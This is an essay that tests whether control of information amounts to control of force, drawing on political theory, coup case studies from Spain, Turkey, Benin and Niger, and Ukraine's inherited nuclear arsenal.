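# Does control of violence reduce to control of information, and what follows for concentrations of power

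## What the claim says and how a case can test it

Armed force depends on information as well as weapons. A commander has to know where the enemy is, a missile crew needs a valid order before it fires, and a general who attacks usually does so because of what he expects the other side to do next. Some writers draw a much larger conclusion, that control of violence comes down to control of information, so whoever controls information ends up controlling force. This reduction claim belongs to political theory and strategic studies, and it matters for how power gathers in a few hands. If it is true, a small group without an army could acquire one by getting hold of the right secrets, networks or minds, and a constitution that carefully divides control of troops and weapons would leave control of information, which matters more, undivided.

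Defenders of the claim have in mind three ways that control of information can give control of force. The first is secrecy. War plans, weapon designs and troop locations lose much of their value once the enemy has them, so a side that keeps its own secrets and learns the other side's can beat a larger force. The second is hacking. Modern forces depend on orders, codes and software, and an intruder who can forge or block these may disable a weapon or turn it on its owner. The third is manipulation. People decide when to fight and whom to obey, so someone may direct an army by shaping what those people believe.

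Artificial intelligence has revived the claim. In *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Tom Davidson lists abilities that could let a few people get around democratic checks, including persuasion, cyber attack and military robots that outfight human soldiers. Persuasion and cyber attack fit the claim well, but the robots fit it less well because somebody still has to build them.

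### Three strengths

Writers seldom say how strong a claim they are making, and there are at least three on offer:

1. *Necessity*: no force works without information.
2. *Sufficiency*: whoever controls information thereby gains control of force.
3. *Margin*: an advantage in information is worth more than an equal advantage in force.

The claim that control of violence requires information is close to a truism, since someone has to know how a weapon works and roughly where to aim it. But this doesn't show that control of violence reduces to control of information. Force also needs food, fuel and ammunition, and few people conclude that control of violence reduces to control of fuel. The defence analyst Martin Libicki made a similar comparison in *What Is Information Warfare?* (1995). He allowed that one side can have better information than the other, but doubted that it could have information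 supremacy, in the sense of keeping the other side off the battlefield altogether, and thought the idea made little more sense than "logistics supremacy".

Only the sufficiency version of the claim is a real reduction, and it is the version that should worry anyone drafting a constitution. Few people state it without a hedge. Arquilla and Ronfeldt (1995) come close in *Cyberwar and Netwar*, an article from the American research institute RAND, which holds that dominance in information alone "may now yield consistent war-winning advantages". Their model is the thirteenth-century Mongol army, which usually faced larger armies yet conquered the largest continental empire ever seen. They attribute this success to absolute dominance of battlefield information, and point to the "arrow riders" who kept field commanders hundreds of miles apart in daily contact. But the Mongols were also light and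 highly mobile, which is a physical advantage, so their victories cannot show what either advantage would have achieved without the other.

The same article also contains the margin version, in its advice to turn the balance of information in one's favour, "especially if the balance of forces is not", and so spend less capital and labour. This version is more modest and more plausible. Its weakness is the word "equal", because a decoded telegram and a tank division have no common measure. The most workable reading is probably to compare what the same money and effort would buy on either side.

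Even then, the answer depends on where an army starts. Suppose its chance of winning rises with the product of its force F and its information I, each counted in units that cost the same. With F = 10 and I = 2, the product is 20. One more unit of information raises it to 30, while one more unit of force raises it to 22. If the army starts with F = 2 and I = 10 instead, the extra unit of force helps more. In this toy model, an army gains more by adding whichever it has less of, so the margin version can be true of one army and false of another.

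If force (F) is zero, the product of force and information (I) is also zero, however large I becomes. Control of information can therefore be sufficient for control of violence only if it gives its holder the use of other people's soldiers or weapons. Hacking and manipulating decisions could in principle do that, but secrecy mostly cannot; it makes the force a side already has more effective.

### Four kinds of information

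"Information" covers four things that work differently. *Targeting information* is knowledge of who and where an opponent is and what he plans. *Command information* is the codes, orders, communication links and software that make weapons and units act. *Technical knowledge* is knowing how to build and use weapons. *Shared expectations* are what soldiers, officials and citizens believe others will do, and these beliefs shape whom they obey.

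What it means to control each of these varies. Targeting information goes stale, sometimes within the hour. Command information comes closest to being owned by one party, since a code opens a lock only for those who have it. Technical knowledge spreads by copying, so a government whose rival steals a bomb design still has the design. Shared expectations are held by thousands of people, so a ruler can influence them with broadcasts and parades but can't take sole possession of them. "Whoever controls information" may therefore not refer to anyone. A government could know the enemy's plans perfectly and still lose control of its communications to a hacker, or lose control of its soldiers because of a rumour.

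Confusion between the kinds has had practical results. In the autumn of 1994 Libicki watched a Pentagon-sponsored war game on information warfare. Red, a middle-income country with a sophisticated electronics industry, planned to attack a neighbour allied with Blue, the United States. Blue's players took information warfare to mean attacking Red's computers with hackers and viruses, while Red's players took it to mean psychological manipulation through the media. The two approaches never met, "even by accident", and since neither side knew how the other's systems worked, nobody could show which moves would have succeeded or what would have counted as success. Libicki concluded that information warfare was not a single technique, and sorted what went under the name into seven weakly related forms.

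Stretching the word "information" until it covers everything is a worse fault than running its kinds together. Libicki quoted an early definition of information warfare by Thomas Rona, which included all competition between adversaries "using information means", from peace through war to reconstruction, and objected that it covered most human activity. Soldiers in a bayonet charge rely on their skill with the weapon, an officer's order to advance, and a belief that the cause is worth dying for. If all of these count as information, the charge becomes an informational event in which the bayonets are secondary, and information explains the outcome of every battle, whichever side wins. No case could then count against the reduction claim, and the claim would not help predict the outcome of the next battle.

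This report counts something as information only if a person could supply, withhold, copy or falsify it without changing any weapon, wall or body. The text of an order counts, as does whether it arrives. A drawing of a rifle also counts, but a soldier's physical training belongs with force because months of drill cannot be sent as a message. Courage and hatred are motives, neither information nor force, so a case they decide does not support the reduction claim. The line is somewhat arbitrary in places. Shared expectations need the most care because the term can easily expand to mean "whatever people think", so here it covers only beliefs about what others will do.

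### From Hume to Toffler

The idea is much older than computers. In *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher David Hume tried to explain why the many submit so easily to the few. He reasoned that because force is always on the side of the governed, "the governors have nothing to ...". He applied this to military despotisms too. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like beasts, but he had to lead his own mamluks or praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion".

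Hume argues that even when people obey a tyrant out of fear, the tyrant's force depends on shared expectations. A tyrant is one man, and his own bodily strength does not reach far. Any power he has beyond that must rest on our opinion or on "the presumed opinion of others". Subjects who seem to fear the tyrant really fear his soldiers, and each soldier who obeys from fear is afraid of the other soldiers, whom he expects to obey. If he stopped expecting them to obey, he would stop being afraid.

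Hume's argument makes one kind of information necessary for control of violence, but falls well short of making it sufficient. Hume did not think that anyone controls opinion. He thought people believe a government has a right to rule largely because it is old, and a usurper could not make his government old by seizing every printing press in the country. Hume's "opinion" is also broader than information in the restricted sense, since it includes views about the public interest and about rights to power and property. In another essay, *Of the Origin of Government*, he thought it probable that one man's ascendancy over multitudes first began in a state of war and was later consolidated by habit, so fighting may have preceded the opinion that came to support such rule.

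Two centuries later, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1970), in *On Violence*, turned Hume's observation into a distinction between power and violence. She complained that theorists from left to right treat violence as the most flagrant form of power. For Arendt, power is people's ability to act together. It belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group holds together. Violence needs implements but can, up to a point, do without large numbers of people. A government always has far better weapons than its rebels, but this advantage counts only while soldiers obey. When they stop, the weapons can change hands, as they did within a few hours in the Hungarian revolution. In her view, whether soldiers obey depends on opinion and on how many people share it. Her example is de Gaulle, who faced a student revolt in Paris in May 1968. Commands alone were not enough to secure his generals'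 support, so he travelled to Germany and won them over with concessions.

Arendt is sometimes read as if she had shown that violence is weak. She held nearly the reverse. "Violence can always destroy power", she wrote, and from a gun barrel comes the quickest and most perfect obedience; what cannot come from it is power. Soviet tanks did prevail over the unarmed resistance of the Czechoslovaks in 1968, and she expected that Gandhi's methods, tried against Stalin or Hitler, would have ended in massacre and submission. The two halves of her argument fit together once one asks whose opinion is at stake. The Czechoslovaks were united against the invasion, but the tank crews went on obeying. Hume had already noted that a government is very secure when opinion favours it among "those who have the force in their hands". (Arendt added that robot soldiers could remove even this dependence.)

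She also described how a ruler may in turn act on opinion. She argued that terror depends almost entirely on keeping people isolated from one another, which the police state does by making anyone a possible informer. People who cannot safely tell each other what they think cannot find out whether others would resist with them. In this case control of information does seem to support violence, though the informers are useful to the ruler only because policemen will act on what they report.

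In *Powershift* (1990), the American futurist Alvin Toffler went further than Hume or Arendt. He treated violence, wealth and knowledge as the main sources of power, and wrote that knowledge had gone from being an adjunct of money and muscle "to being their very essence" (quoted in The Marginalian's *Powershift*, 2012). He gave his reasoning in a list of assumptions at the back of the book, which the blog Wirearchy reproduces in *Alvin Toffler’s “PowerShift” … 25 Core Assumptions*. He argued that violence is the least versatile source of power because it chiefly punishes, whereas wealth can also reward. Knowledge is the most versatile because people can use it to persuade others that what they want is in those others' own interest, and to head off situations that would call for violence or money.

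Soldiers took this as a statement about war. In *Executive Book Report*, Second Lieutenant Michael Castagna told fellow US Marines that information was quickly becoming more important than "even brute military might". This was his own interpretation, and it amounts to the margin version. In an interview that Elon University reproduces, Toffler himself spoke of a shift since about 1980 to warfare based on "information superiority".

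The argument has two problems. First, versatility is weak evidence of what would prevail in a conflict, because a tool with a single use may be decisive when that use is the one needed. Second, Toffler's "knowledge" becomes too broad, as Rona's definition did. By his eighth chapter, as quoted in The Marginalian, the word includes values, imagination, intuition and the products of passion, so it is unsurprising that everything seems to depend on knowledge.

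Toffler's remarks on concentration hold up better. He thought knowledge was even more unevenly spread than arms or wealth. He also thought too much concentrated power was dangerous, as under Stalin and Hitler, and so was too little, as in Lebanon's civil strife. If sufficiency were true, the uneven spread of knowledge would produce an uneven spread of force. But knowledge can be copied, and Toffler believed that redistributing it could redistribute the other sources of power. The reduction claim alone therefore does not determine whether power becomes more concentrated or more widely spread.

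### Brute force and coercion

Toffler's ranking rests on the idea that violence is mainly for punishing. This leaves out a distinction that the economist Thomas Schelling had already drawn in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his *Arms and Influence* (1966), "between taking what you want and making someone give it to you". Brute force means taking the thing or destroying it. It only has to overcome the enemy's strength and can ignore his wishes, so it works on floods and weeds as well as on armies. Coercion means threatening harm to make someone give the thing up, so it depends on what the victim chooses.

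Coercion therefore needs a good deal of information to pass between the parties. The coercer has to know what the victim treasures and fears. The victim has to know what the coercer wants, and has to believe both that the harm will come if he refuses and that it will not come if he complies. Certain death "may stun him, but it gives him no choice". In Schelling's everyday example, a driver forces his way through a junction by threatening a collision. This works only if the other driver sees him, and it fails against an empty car. In the next chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling adds that persuading others one would fight abroad takes intentions and a convincing way of communicating them, as well as military capability.

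So the reduction claim should be strongest where violence is coercive. A threat can succeed without a shot if the victim believes it, and a bluff can succeed without a weapon, which is about the closest information comes to being sufficient on its own. The claim should be weakest where one side simply wants the other dead, gone or locked up and has the means to do it. That side still needs enough information to find its target, but the victim doesn't have to understand anything or receive any message.

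But brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration", and most of what rulers want from people, such as taxes, labour and military service, requires it. Schelling finds both methods in the career of Genghis Khan, who at first exterminated the people he defeated because he saw them as a danger, and later drove captives ahead of his army so that a town which resisted would kill its own people first. This is another reason to doubt that the arrow riders alone explain the Mongol empire.

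According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), an introduction written for practitioners, most officers do not see killing and dying as just a form of communication. They have a point, in that a threat usually persuades because of what the coercer has already done or plainly could do. Schelling would have accepted this. He noted that the American troops holding Mexico City in 1847 did not have to say what they could do to it, because the Mexican government had seen American guns pound Vera Cruz into surrender earlier that year.

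### The test

One can test the reduction claim on a case by asking whether the outcome would have changed if somebody had known something different but each side had the same force, and then whether it would have changed with different force but the same knowledge. If the winner would have won anyway without the information, necessity fails in that case. If the side with better information lost because it had too few troops, that counts against sufficiency, and one clear case is enough to refute it, because sufficiency is a claim about whoever controls information. A win by the better-informed side is much weaker evidence, since the force already available may have made the win possible. The margin version needs a finer comparison, between changes in information and in force that would have taken about the same resources.

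Historians have long reasoned like this about events that happen only once. *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments, and Singular Causal Analysis in History* (2022) traces the practice to Max Weber and describes it as a search for difference makers. Jeong (2025), in *When to Use Counterfactuals in Causal Historiography*, starts from a similar framework, in which causal claims about the past are claims about how variables depend on one another. In *The logic of counterfactual analysis in case-study explanation*, Mahoney and Barrenechea find that questions about necessary conditions are among the most useful for single cases. This makes sense because asking whether a factor was necessary only requires imagining the same situation without it, whereas asking whether it was sufficient raises questions about every other situation in which it might have been present.

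In an invented test case, a guard with a pistol watches a prisoner behind a steel door that opens with a four-digit code. The prisoner does not know the code, so he stays in. If he learns the code and nothing else changes, he can walk out while the guard is asleep down the corridor, but a guard facing the door can stop him with the pistol. The outcomes are the same if the prisoner does not know the code but has a tool that cuts through the hinges. The code is therefore not necessary for escape, because the cutter works as well, and it is sufficient only while the guard sleeps. The case best supports the margin version of the claim, since glancing over the guard's shoulder for the code is easier than smuggling a cutter into a cell.

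Suppose next that the prisoner gets hold of the pistol through the bars. If the door had an ordinary key, in the guard's pocket and within reach, he could use brute force by shooting the guard and taking the key. A code in the guard's head would be lost if the prisoner shot him, so the prisoner has to threaten him instead, and the guard has to believe that he will live if he talks.

In real cases, information and force usually act together, so their contributions can't be measured separately. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, one can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to ask how much of the wall each man built. Similarly, the test can show that a change in information or force would have altered the outcome, but not what percentage of a victory was due to intelligence.

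A counterfactual test also needs limits on which changes it allows. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, warns against "counterfactuals of convenience", which people build to support a conclusion they already hold. The usual safeguard is to change as little of the past as possible. Extinct's *Counterfactual History & The Minimal Rewrite Rule* connects that rule with the difficulty that in some systems the causes cannot change one at a time. This is often true of armies. An army may scout better because it has more aircraft, in which case its force has changed along with its information. The best cases are those in which information or force changed almost alone, as when a codebreaker reads a plan before either side has moved its troops.

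Finally, a test has to specify which outcome it is about and whether that outcome is an individual's or a government's. Schelling observes that when German bombers struck London in 1940, the bombs worked on Londoners as pure violence, something to flee from, while for Churchill's government they were a cause of inefficiency, much as if they had hit the railways. Whether fear decided the outcome therefore depends on whether the outcome is a typist's decision to go to work or the government's decision to go on fighting.

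## Coups, and whether the broadcasting station or the barracks decides them

Coups are a good first case because both sides draw on the same army. A few hundred soldiers seize a palace or a parliament while most of the country's troops stay in barracks, waiting to see what happens. Whichever side those troops back will have almost all the force, so the balance depends on what a few dozen commanders decide that night. If Hume's point about the tyrant and his guards holds anywhere, it should hold here.

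### Joining the winning side

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that most officers caught up in a coup are trying to end up on the winning side. He treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). An officer who backs the loser may face a firing squad, and may get his own men killed for nothing. He also has to weigh the risk of civil war. In a 2022 interview, Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion*, Singh recalls officers who would have preferred one side but backed the other because it seemed to be winning and they did not want to drag the country into bloodshed. He thinks the Spanish Civil War, which began as a coup that neither won nor collapsed, still haunts soldiers.

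Plotters therefore try to make their success look certain. Singh calls this "making a fact", and a review in Australian Outlook describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing most of the army has already defected. A broadcast does this better than a hundred private messages, because every officer who hears it knows the others have heard it too.

A small example shows how this works. Two units, A and B, have commanders who cannot talk to each other. A's commander would like a new government and B's would like to keep the old one, but both would rather give way than fight each other. With invented numbers for how much each commander values each result, their choices look like this:

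| | B joins the coup | B stays loyal |
|---|---|---|
| A joins the coup | A gets 3, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |
| A stays loyal | A gets 0, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

If A joins the coup, B does better by joining too (2 rather than 0), and if A stays loyal, B does better by staying loyal (3 rather than 0). The same is true for A. So there are two stable outcomes, both units joining or both staying loyal, because in either one a commander who switches alone does worse. Game theorists call this the "battle of the sexes", after a couple who want to spend the evening together but disagree about where to go. Singh uses this game in his analysis, as the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz explains in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

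The outcome depends on what each commander expects the other to do. Let p be B's commander's estimate of the probability that A will join. Joining is then worth 2p to him on average and loyalty is worth 3(1 − p), so he joins if p is above 3/5. By the same arithmetic, A's commander joins if he puts the chance of B's joining above 2/5. If each puts the other's chance of joining at 1/2, A rebels, B resists, and they get the fight that neither wanted. A broadcast can change these estimates without adding soldiers to either side. If a general announces on television that the army has taken power, and both estimates rise above 3/5, both units join and the announcement comes true. If a speech by the president pushes both estimates below 2/5, both units stay loyal.

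Suppose B could crush A within the hour, and its commander values that result at 2.5 instead of the 0 in the table. A broadcast would then achieve nothing, because he does better by staying loyal whatever A does. If A's commander knows this, he stays loyal too, and the outcome in which both join is no longer stable. A coup is therefore a coordination game only while the commanders would rather give in than fight.

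Singh and his rivals disagree about how often that condition holds. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, describes two older views. One, which he associates with Edward Luttwak's handbook for plotters, treats a coup as a small battle that the stronger and more skilful side wins. The other treats it as an election among officers, who back whichever side they agree with. Singh rejects the election view because the officers he interviewed mostly told him that their politics had little effect on their choice. He rejects the battle view because men who hope to govern a country are reluctant to wreck it, and usually surrender or flee once they start losing. Luttwak is less of a pure battle theorist than this suggests. In the preface to a revised edition of *Coup D'État*, he describes a coup as a kind of politics that needs "guns as an aid to persuasion", and adds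 that plotters now gain little from seizing "the radio station", since even very small countries may have a dozen.

### What the figures can show

Singh spent 300 hours talking to participants in ten Ghanaian coup attempts, according to Marginal Revolution's *Are military coups based on popular opinion?* (2016), and analysed every attempt he could find worldwide from 1950 to 2000. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) gives his totals as 471 attempts and 238 successes, or about half. He sorted the attempts by the rank of their leaders. Generals usually led those from the top, majors or colonels led those from the middle, and enlisted men or officers no higher than captain led those from the bottom. The middle and bottom together account for 197 attempts, which leaves 274 from the top. Singh found that the chance of success rises with the leaders' rank.

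In their own count of 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017, Albrecht and colleagues grouped leaders by closeness to power instead of by rank alone. Officers who already belonged to the political elite, such as chiefs of staff and members of a ruling junta, succeeded in 76.4% of their attempts, compared with 29% for officers outside it.

Generals probably do better because many people expect one another to obey them, which is roughly how Singh reads the pattern. They also command more men, which seems to fit the battle view, but majors and colonels lead the fighting units. If the troops a plotter leads directly decided coups, these middle ranks should do best. The figures can't settle the question, though, because a general can also order battalions loyal to the government out of the capital, and may be more careful to strike only when he is likely to win.

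Singh's detailed cases may also not generalise far, because seven of the eight are Ghanaian. Orbach points out that a sample starting in 1950 leaves out the coups of interwar Europe and Japan.

Singh's remaining case study is better evidence because the stronger side lost. In August 1991 the senior Soviet commanders backed an attempt to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, led the resistance with far less force. According to Orbach's summary, Yeltsin's camp spread the story, much of it untrue, that the plotters were decrepit old men whose soldiers were deserting in great numbers. The plotters became almost certain that their troops would not obey, called off an attack on the parliament at the last moment, and soon collapsed. They would probably have attacked if they had trusted the same divisions more, although it is unclear whether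 the soldiers would have fired.

### Spain, February 1981

The Spanish coup attempt of 23 February 1981 began with considerable force. Lieutenant Colonel Antonio Tejero led more than 250 armed civil guards, members of a militarised police force, into the lower house of parliament. They held its 350 members for over 17 hours, according to Spain in English (2026). At the same time, General Jaime Milans del Bosch rebelled in Valencia with 2,000 men and fifty tanks, according to The Olive Press (2026). Euronews (2026) describes another plotter, General Alfonso Armada, formerly of the royal household, who hoped to step in as a saviour and lead a coalition government.

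The plotters of Spain's 1981 coup told the rest of the army that the king wanted it. Ara's *The documents from February 23rd support the official version of the coup* (2026) recounts that Armada, Milans del Bosch and Tejero all claimed to speak for Juan Carlos. But they had left him free in his palace with a telephone, and he refused to let Armada in. Catalan News' *Declassified documents reveal that 6 intelligence agents were involved in 1981 coup* quotes a record, declassified by the Spanish government in February 2026, in which he orders Milans del Bosch to stop: "This must end once and for all." He then went on television in military uniform, with his medals, to oppose the coup, and it collapsed. Singh, interviewed in On the Media's *Breaking news consumers handbook military coup edition*, says that the king defeated the coup with this broadcast.

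The king's telephone calls may have mattered more than his television broadcast. The historian Roberto Muñoz Bolaños, in *La V Región Militar durante el golpe de Estado del 23-F*, quotes the king's recollection that he had things under control before he appeared on screen, because he had already spoken to most of the captains-general, who commanded the military regions. Muñoz Bolaños disputes the official version, in which these men simply obeyed. In Zaragoza, Lieutenant General Antonio Elícegui wanted to support the coup but held back because he could not get the full support of his fellow commanders. Muñoz Bolaños concludes that the coup failed because the army's leaders were divided, and that the generals who favoured it stayed out to avoid a clash with their colleagues. His explanation closely fits Singh's theory.

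If the plotters had seized the king and cut his telephone lines, the same generals would have commanded the same troops, but they would have heard only that the king was behind the coup. Elícegui wanted others to join him and might well have moved, and each general who moved would have made it easier for the next to follow. According to declassified files cited in Ara's *Often, it's a botched job and nothing important comes of it* (2026), some of the plotters apparently came to regret leaving the king at liberty. But Ara's *The February 23rd update* (2026) argues that Tejero struck too early and left most of his fellow conspirators in limbo, so the coup might have failed even if the king had stayed silent.

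The king's order did have force behind it, but that force was the same army that had to choose whether to obey him. He could stop the coup without fighting the tanks in Valencia if he convinced the other regional commanders that their colleagues would not join it, and that took only a few telephone calls. This is the strongest support that coups give to the margin version of the reduction claim.

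The effect depended on who was speaking, though. Orbach describes a similar turn in Tokyo in February 1936, when junior officers with more than a thousand soldiers occupied much of the city centre. Undecided officers had begun to lean towards the rebels when the emperor ordered the army, which regarded him as divine, to put the rebels down. After that, no officer of importance could support them. Orbach counts this against Singh, as proof that ideology matters in coups. The two views are compatible if ideology explains why each officer expected the others to obey the emperor. But the importance of the speaker limits what plotters can achieve by broadcasting. They could have read out the king's exact words in Madrid, or the emperor's in Tokyo, without having the same effect, because they lacked the monarch's authority.

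### Turkey, July 2016

The plotters in Turkey's 2016 coup attempt took the broadcasting station and still lost. At about 10 p.m. on 15 July, according to the timeline of the state-run Anadolu Agency, soldiers seized the state broadcaster TRT and the General Staff headquarters in Ankara, along with two bridges over the Bosphorus in Istanbul. Soon afterwards a TRT newsreader, with a gun to her head according to the Turkish Foreign Ministry, read out the plotters' announcement, which declared a curfew and told people to stay at home.

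But the plotters failed to capture any leader of the ruling party, and they left private television, mobile phones and social media running, according to SBS's *Turkey's '20th century coup'*. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who was on holiday at the coast, made a video call to the private channel CNN Türk. Middle East Eye describes the presenter holding a phone up to the camera while Erdoğan told people to go out into the streets. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup. According to *President Erdoğan’s statement and the liberation of CNN Türk from occupation* (2016), in the pro-government newspaper Yeni Şafak, soldiers then raided CNN Türk and cut its broadcast, until police, helped by a crowd, detained them and the channel came back on air.

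There was also a lot of shooting. *Failed Coup Attempt in Turkey* (Kozak, Pavlik and Cafarella, 2016) reports that rebel aircraft struck the intelligence service's headquarters and the presidential palace, and bombed parliament while deputies were inside. The government took almost 22 hours to put the coup down. The pro-government Daily Sabah's *Timeline of the July 15 Gülenist coup attempt* (2017) counts 249 dead and more than 2,100 wounded.

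Orbach and Rabinowitz both cite Turkey's failed coup against Singh, since the plotters seized the station just as his theory advises. Orbach adds that civilians in the streets played a large part in the defeat, although Singh had concluded that civilians hardly matter. About a week after the attempt, Singh had already said in the On the Media interview that the plotters used the station badly. They had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement. Singh argued that a general who shows his face is more convincing, because viewers assume he would not take such a risk unless he expected to win. He also thinks heavy violence is a sign of weak plotters, who use force to make up for support they don't have.

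The explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute. When plotters hold the station, a defender of the theory can credit a win to their message and blame a loss on poor delivery. Rabinowitz notes that Singh also attributes Hugo Chávez's failed coup in Venezuela to a garbled message. Such an explanation is of little use unless someone can judge the quality of a broadcast without knowing how the coup ended.

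As with Lewontin's wall, Erdoğan's victory can't be divided between his message and the men with guns. His call reached the public because the plotters had not yet sent soldiers to CNN Türk, and the channel returned because police retook the building. If the plotters had used the same number of men to cut off the private channels at ten o'clock, the undecided units would have had much less reason to think the government had survived. Stevenson (2016), in *Coup failure*, reported from Istanbul that the attempt had come far closer to success than many realised, so a change of that size could have been enough. But without police or loyal troops, the president's appeal would have sent unarmed people alone against tanks and aircraft.

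### Benin, December 2025

In Benin, unlike Turkey, the soldiers went on screen themselves, as a group led by a colonel, and announced on state television on 7 December 2025 that they had removed President Patrice Talon. By the government's account, which ThePrint reports, they had first tried to seize Talon at his residence, where they clashed with the Republican Guard and both sides took casualties. They then went to the television station and held it for a time before loyal forces drove them out. They retreated to the Togbin military base, where loyal troops surrounded them and Nigerian aircraft bombed them, defeating the coup.

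The government had an interest in how this story was told, but other accounts are consistent with it. International IDEA's *Government foils coup attempt amid election preparations* (2025) also lists attacks on the homes of Talon and senior officers before the broadcast. allAfrica's *Inside Details of Nigeria's Military Operation That Foiled Coup in Benin Republic* describes gunfire across several neighbourhoods of Cotonou, the main city, followed by armed men appearing on television.

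The soldiers attacked the residence before they made their announcement, and the outcome of that fight determined whether the announcement could be believed. The attack failed, so when they declared that Talon was out of office, he was alive and free, and the guard that had just beaten them off knew it. A better speech might have brought over a few more units, but the president could still have contradicted it. If the attack had succeeded, the same announcement would have been true, and most of the army would have had good reason to go along with it.

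Nigeria's role is harder to judge. Nnamdi Obasi reports in *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* that President Bola Tinubu of Nigeria sent aircraft and troops after Talon's government asked for help. By the government's own account, the plotters lost the station before the air strikes on their base, which suggests that loyal troops might have won without the bombing, though more slowly and with greater losses. The strikes probably also showed any undecided Beninese officer that joining the coup meant fighting a much larger neighbour.

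### Troops who do not wait

A revolt in neighbouring Niger in August 2026 went much the same way. Young soldiers, angry at worsening militant violence under the ruling junta, took officers hostage at an air base in the capital, Niamey, and opened fire on other sites. According to a security source quoted in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026), rebels tried to enter the presidential palace and the presidential guard pushed them back. State television went off the air for just over an hour, then returned with a statement from the defence minister. The guard then retook the base. AP (2026) reported that Russia's Africa Corps gave the guard air and ground support, and that dozens of soldiers were killed or arrested.

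Singh's theory and the battle view both predict this result, because the rebels were junior, do not appear to have announced a new government, and faced stronger opponents. The revolt may not have been a coup in the strict sense, since Albrecht and colleagues exclude mutinies not meant to take over the government. But an analyst told AP that more forces were heading to the capital and that it was unclear which side they were coming to support, which looks like a coordination game.

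The presidential guard, by contrast, fought at the palace in Niamey without waiting to see which way the rest of the army would go, as Benin's Republican Guard had at Talon's residence. A broadcast is unlikely to sway a guard unit, because its officers will probably lose their positions, and perhaps their lives, if the president falls. Rabinowitz finds similar resistance in one of Singh's own Ghanaian cases. In 1967 the plotters controlled the news well enough to discourage senior officers from opposing them and nearly won, but loyal mid-ranking officers confronted and arrested them.

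Foreign forces are even further outside the game. A Nigerian pilot over Cotonou gains nothing by siding with the Beninese majority, and the same would be true of machines that didn't need to be persuaded to fight. Their arrival is like changing the table so that B can crush A, which makes staying loyal the better choice whatever the others do.

Shared expectations therefore decide a coup when most of the armed men are waiting to see what the others do and no committed unit is strong enough to win before they choose a side. This was largely true in Madrid and Moscow, and much less so in Cotonou. The plotters in Ankara and Cotonou held the state broadcaster and lost, so controlling information is not enough to win a coup if it means controlling the station. The claim that it is enough seems more plausible if it means controlling shared expectations, but nobody in these cases controlled them.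 Even Juan Carlos could only influence them, since the general in Zaragoza was watching his colleagues as well as the king.

A ruler can depend less on what his officers expect of one another by keeping a well-armed guard or a foreign protector. But the guard has officers too, and they may overthrow him. Niger's presidential guard saved the country's ruler, Abdourahamane Tchiani, in 2026, but he was commanding that same guard when he overthrew the previous president in 2023.

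## The nuclear warheads Ukraine held without their launch codes

The failed Moscow coup of August 1991 hastened the end of the Soviet Union, and by December its nuclear weapons were in four independent countries. Soldiers who change sides in a coup take their rifles with them, but a nuclear missile crew can't fire without a code that someone else holds. Ukraine had missiles on its territory while another government had the codes, which makes it a clearer example than most of force separated from command information.

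*Non-Proliferation and State Succession* (Budjeryn, 2022) counts 176 intercontinental missiles in Ukraine, carrying 1,240 warheads, and 44 long-range bombers with about 600 nuclear cruise missiles. These were strategic weapons, aimed at the United States. Ukraine also had some 2,600 tactical weapons, with shorter ranges or smaller yields. Totals for the strategic warheads vary. *The Soviet Nuclear Weapon Legacy* (De Andreis and Calogero, 1995) gives 1,568 under the counting rules of the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, which credited bombers with fewer warheads than they carried. The National Security Archive (2019), a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, says that over 1,900 strategic weapons eventually left Ukraine. By any of these counts, Ukraine had the third-largest nuclear arsenal in the world, with more warheads than Britain, France and China combined.

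The tactical weapons had gone to Russia by the middle of 1992, and the last strategic warheads followed by June 1996.

### Orders, codes and locks

*Break-Up of the U.S.S.R* (Blair, 1992) describes how the Soviet Union designed its launch system to fire on a genuine order and nothing else. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, interviewed former Soviet launch officers. The president gave his direction to the defence minister, who passed it to the general staff, which then released codes to the firing units. Nobody at the top could send the whole series of codes alone. Electronic blocking devices kept the missiles from firing until the codes arrived, so a crew that believed a forged order could not have launched without them.

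The American version of such a lock is the permissive action link. It is often built into the warhead, and it prevents anyone from releasing or detonating the weapon without the right code. Some missiles and bombers instead have a similar lock on the launcher or bomb rack.

The launch codes count as information, but the locks on the warheads are hardware and count as force. Moscow's codes mattered in Ukraine only because the Soviet Union had fitted the locks earlier, when Moscow controlled the weapons outright.

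In December 1991 most of the former republics agreed to keep this system undivided under the Commonwealth of Independent States, the loose association that replaced the union. According to Budjeryn, launch authority rested with Boris Yeltsin, president of newly independent Russia, and with the commander of the Commonwealth's forces. Long underground cables ran from the missile fields directly to Moscow, and nobody could simply divide the network along the new borders.

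### Guarding, blocking and launching

Much of the confusion about Ukraine comes from using "control" for three different abilities: guarding a warhead, stopping its launch, and ordering its launch. A government can have the first without the second, or the second without the third.

Ukraine became able to guard the weapons during 1992 and 1993, as the troops around them swore loyalty to the new state. Ukrainians also took over the central storage sites for warheads, a detail historians have only recently settled. Budjeryn had written in *Inheriting the Bomb* (2022) that Moscow kept control of these sites, but she accepted a correction from Steven Pifer, an American diplomat who had taken part in the negotiations, when they discussed the book in *The Disintegration of the USSR* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025). Pifer recalled Ukrainian officials saying in 1993 that their own men ran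 the sites, which retired Russian officers later confirmed to him. Budjeryn also cited a general who dated the handover to 1992. The senior missile commanders, however, kept their old Soviet oath until early 1994.

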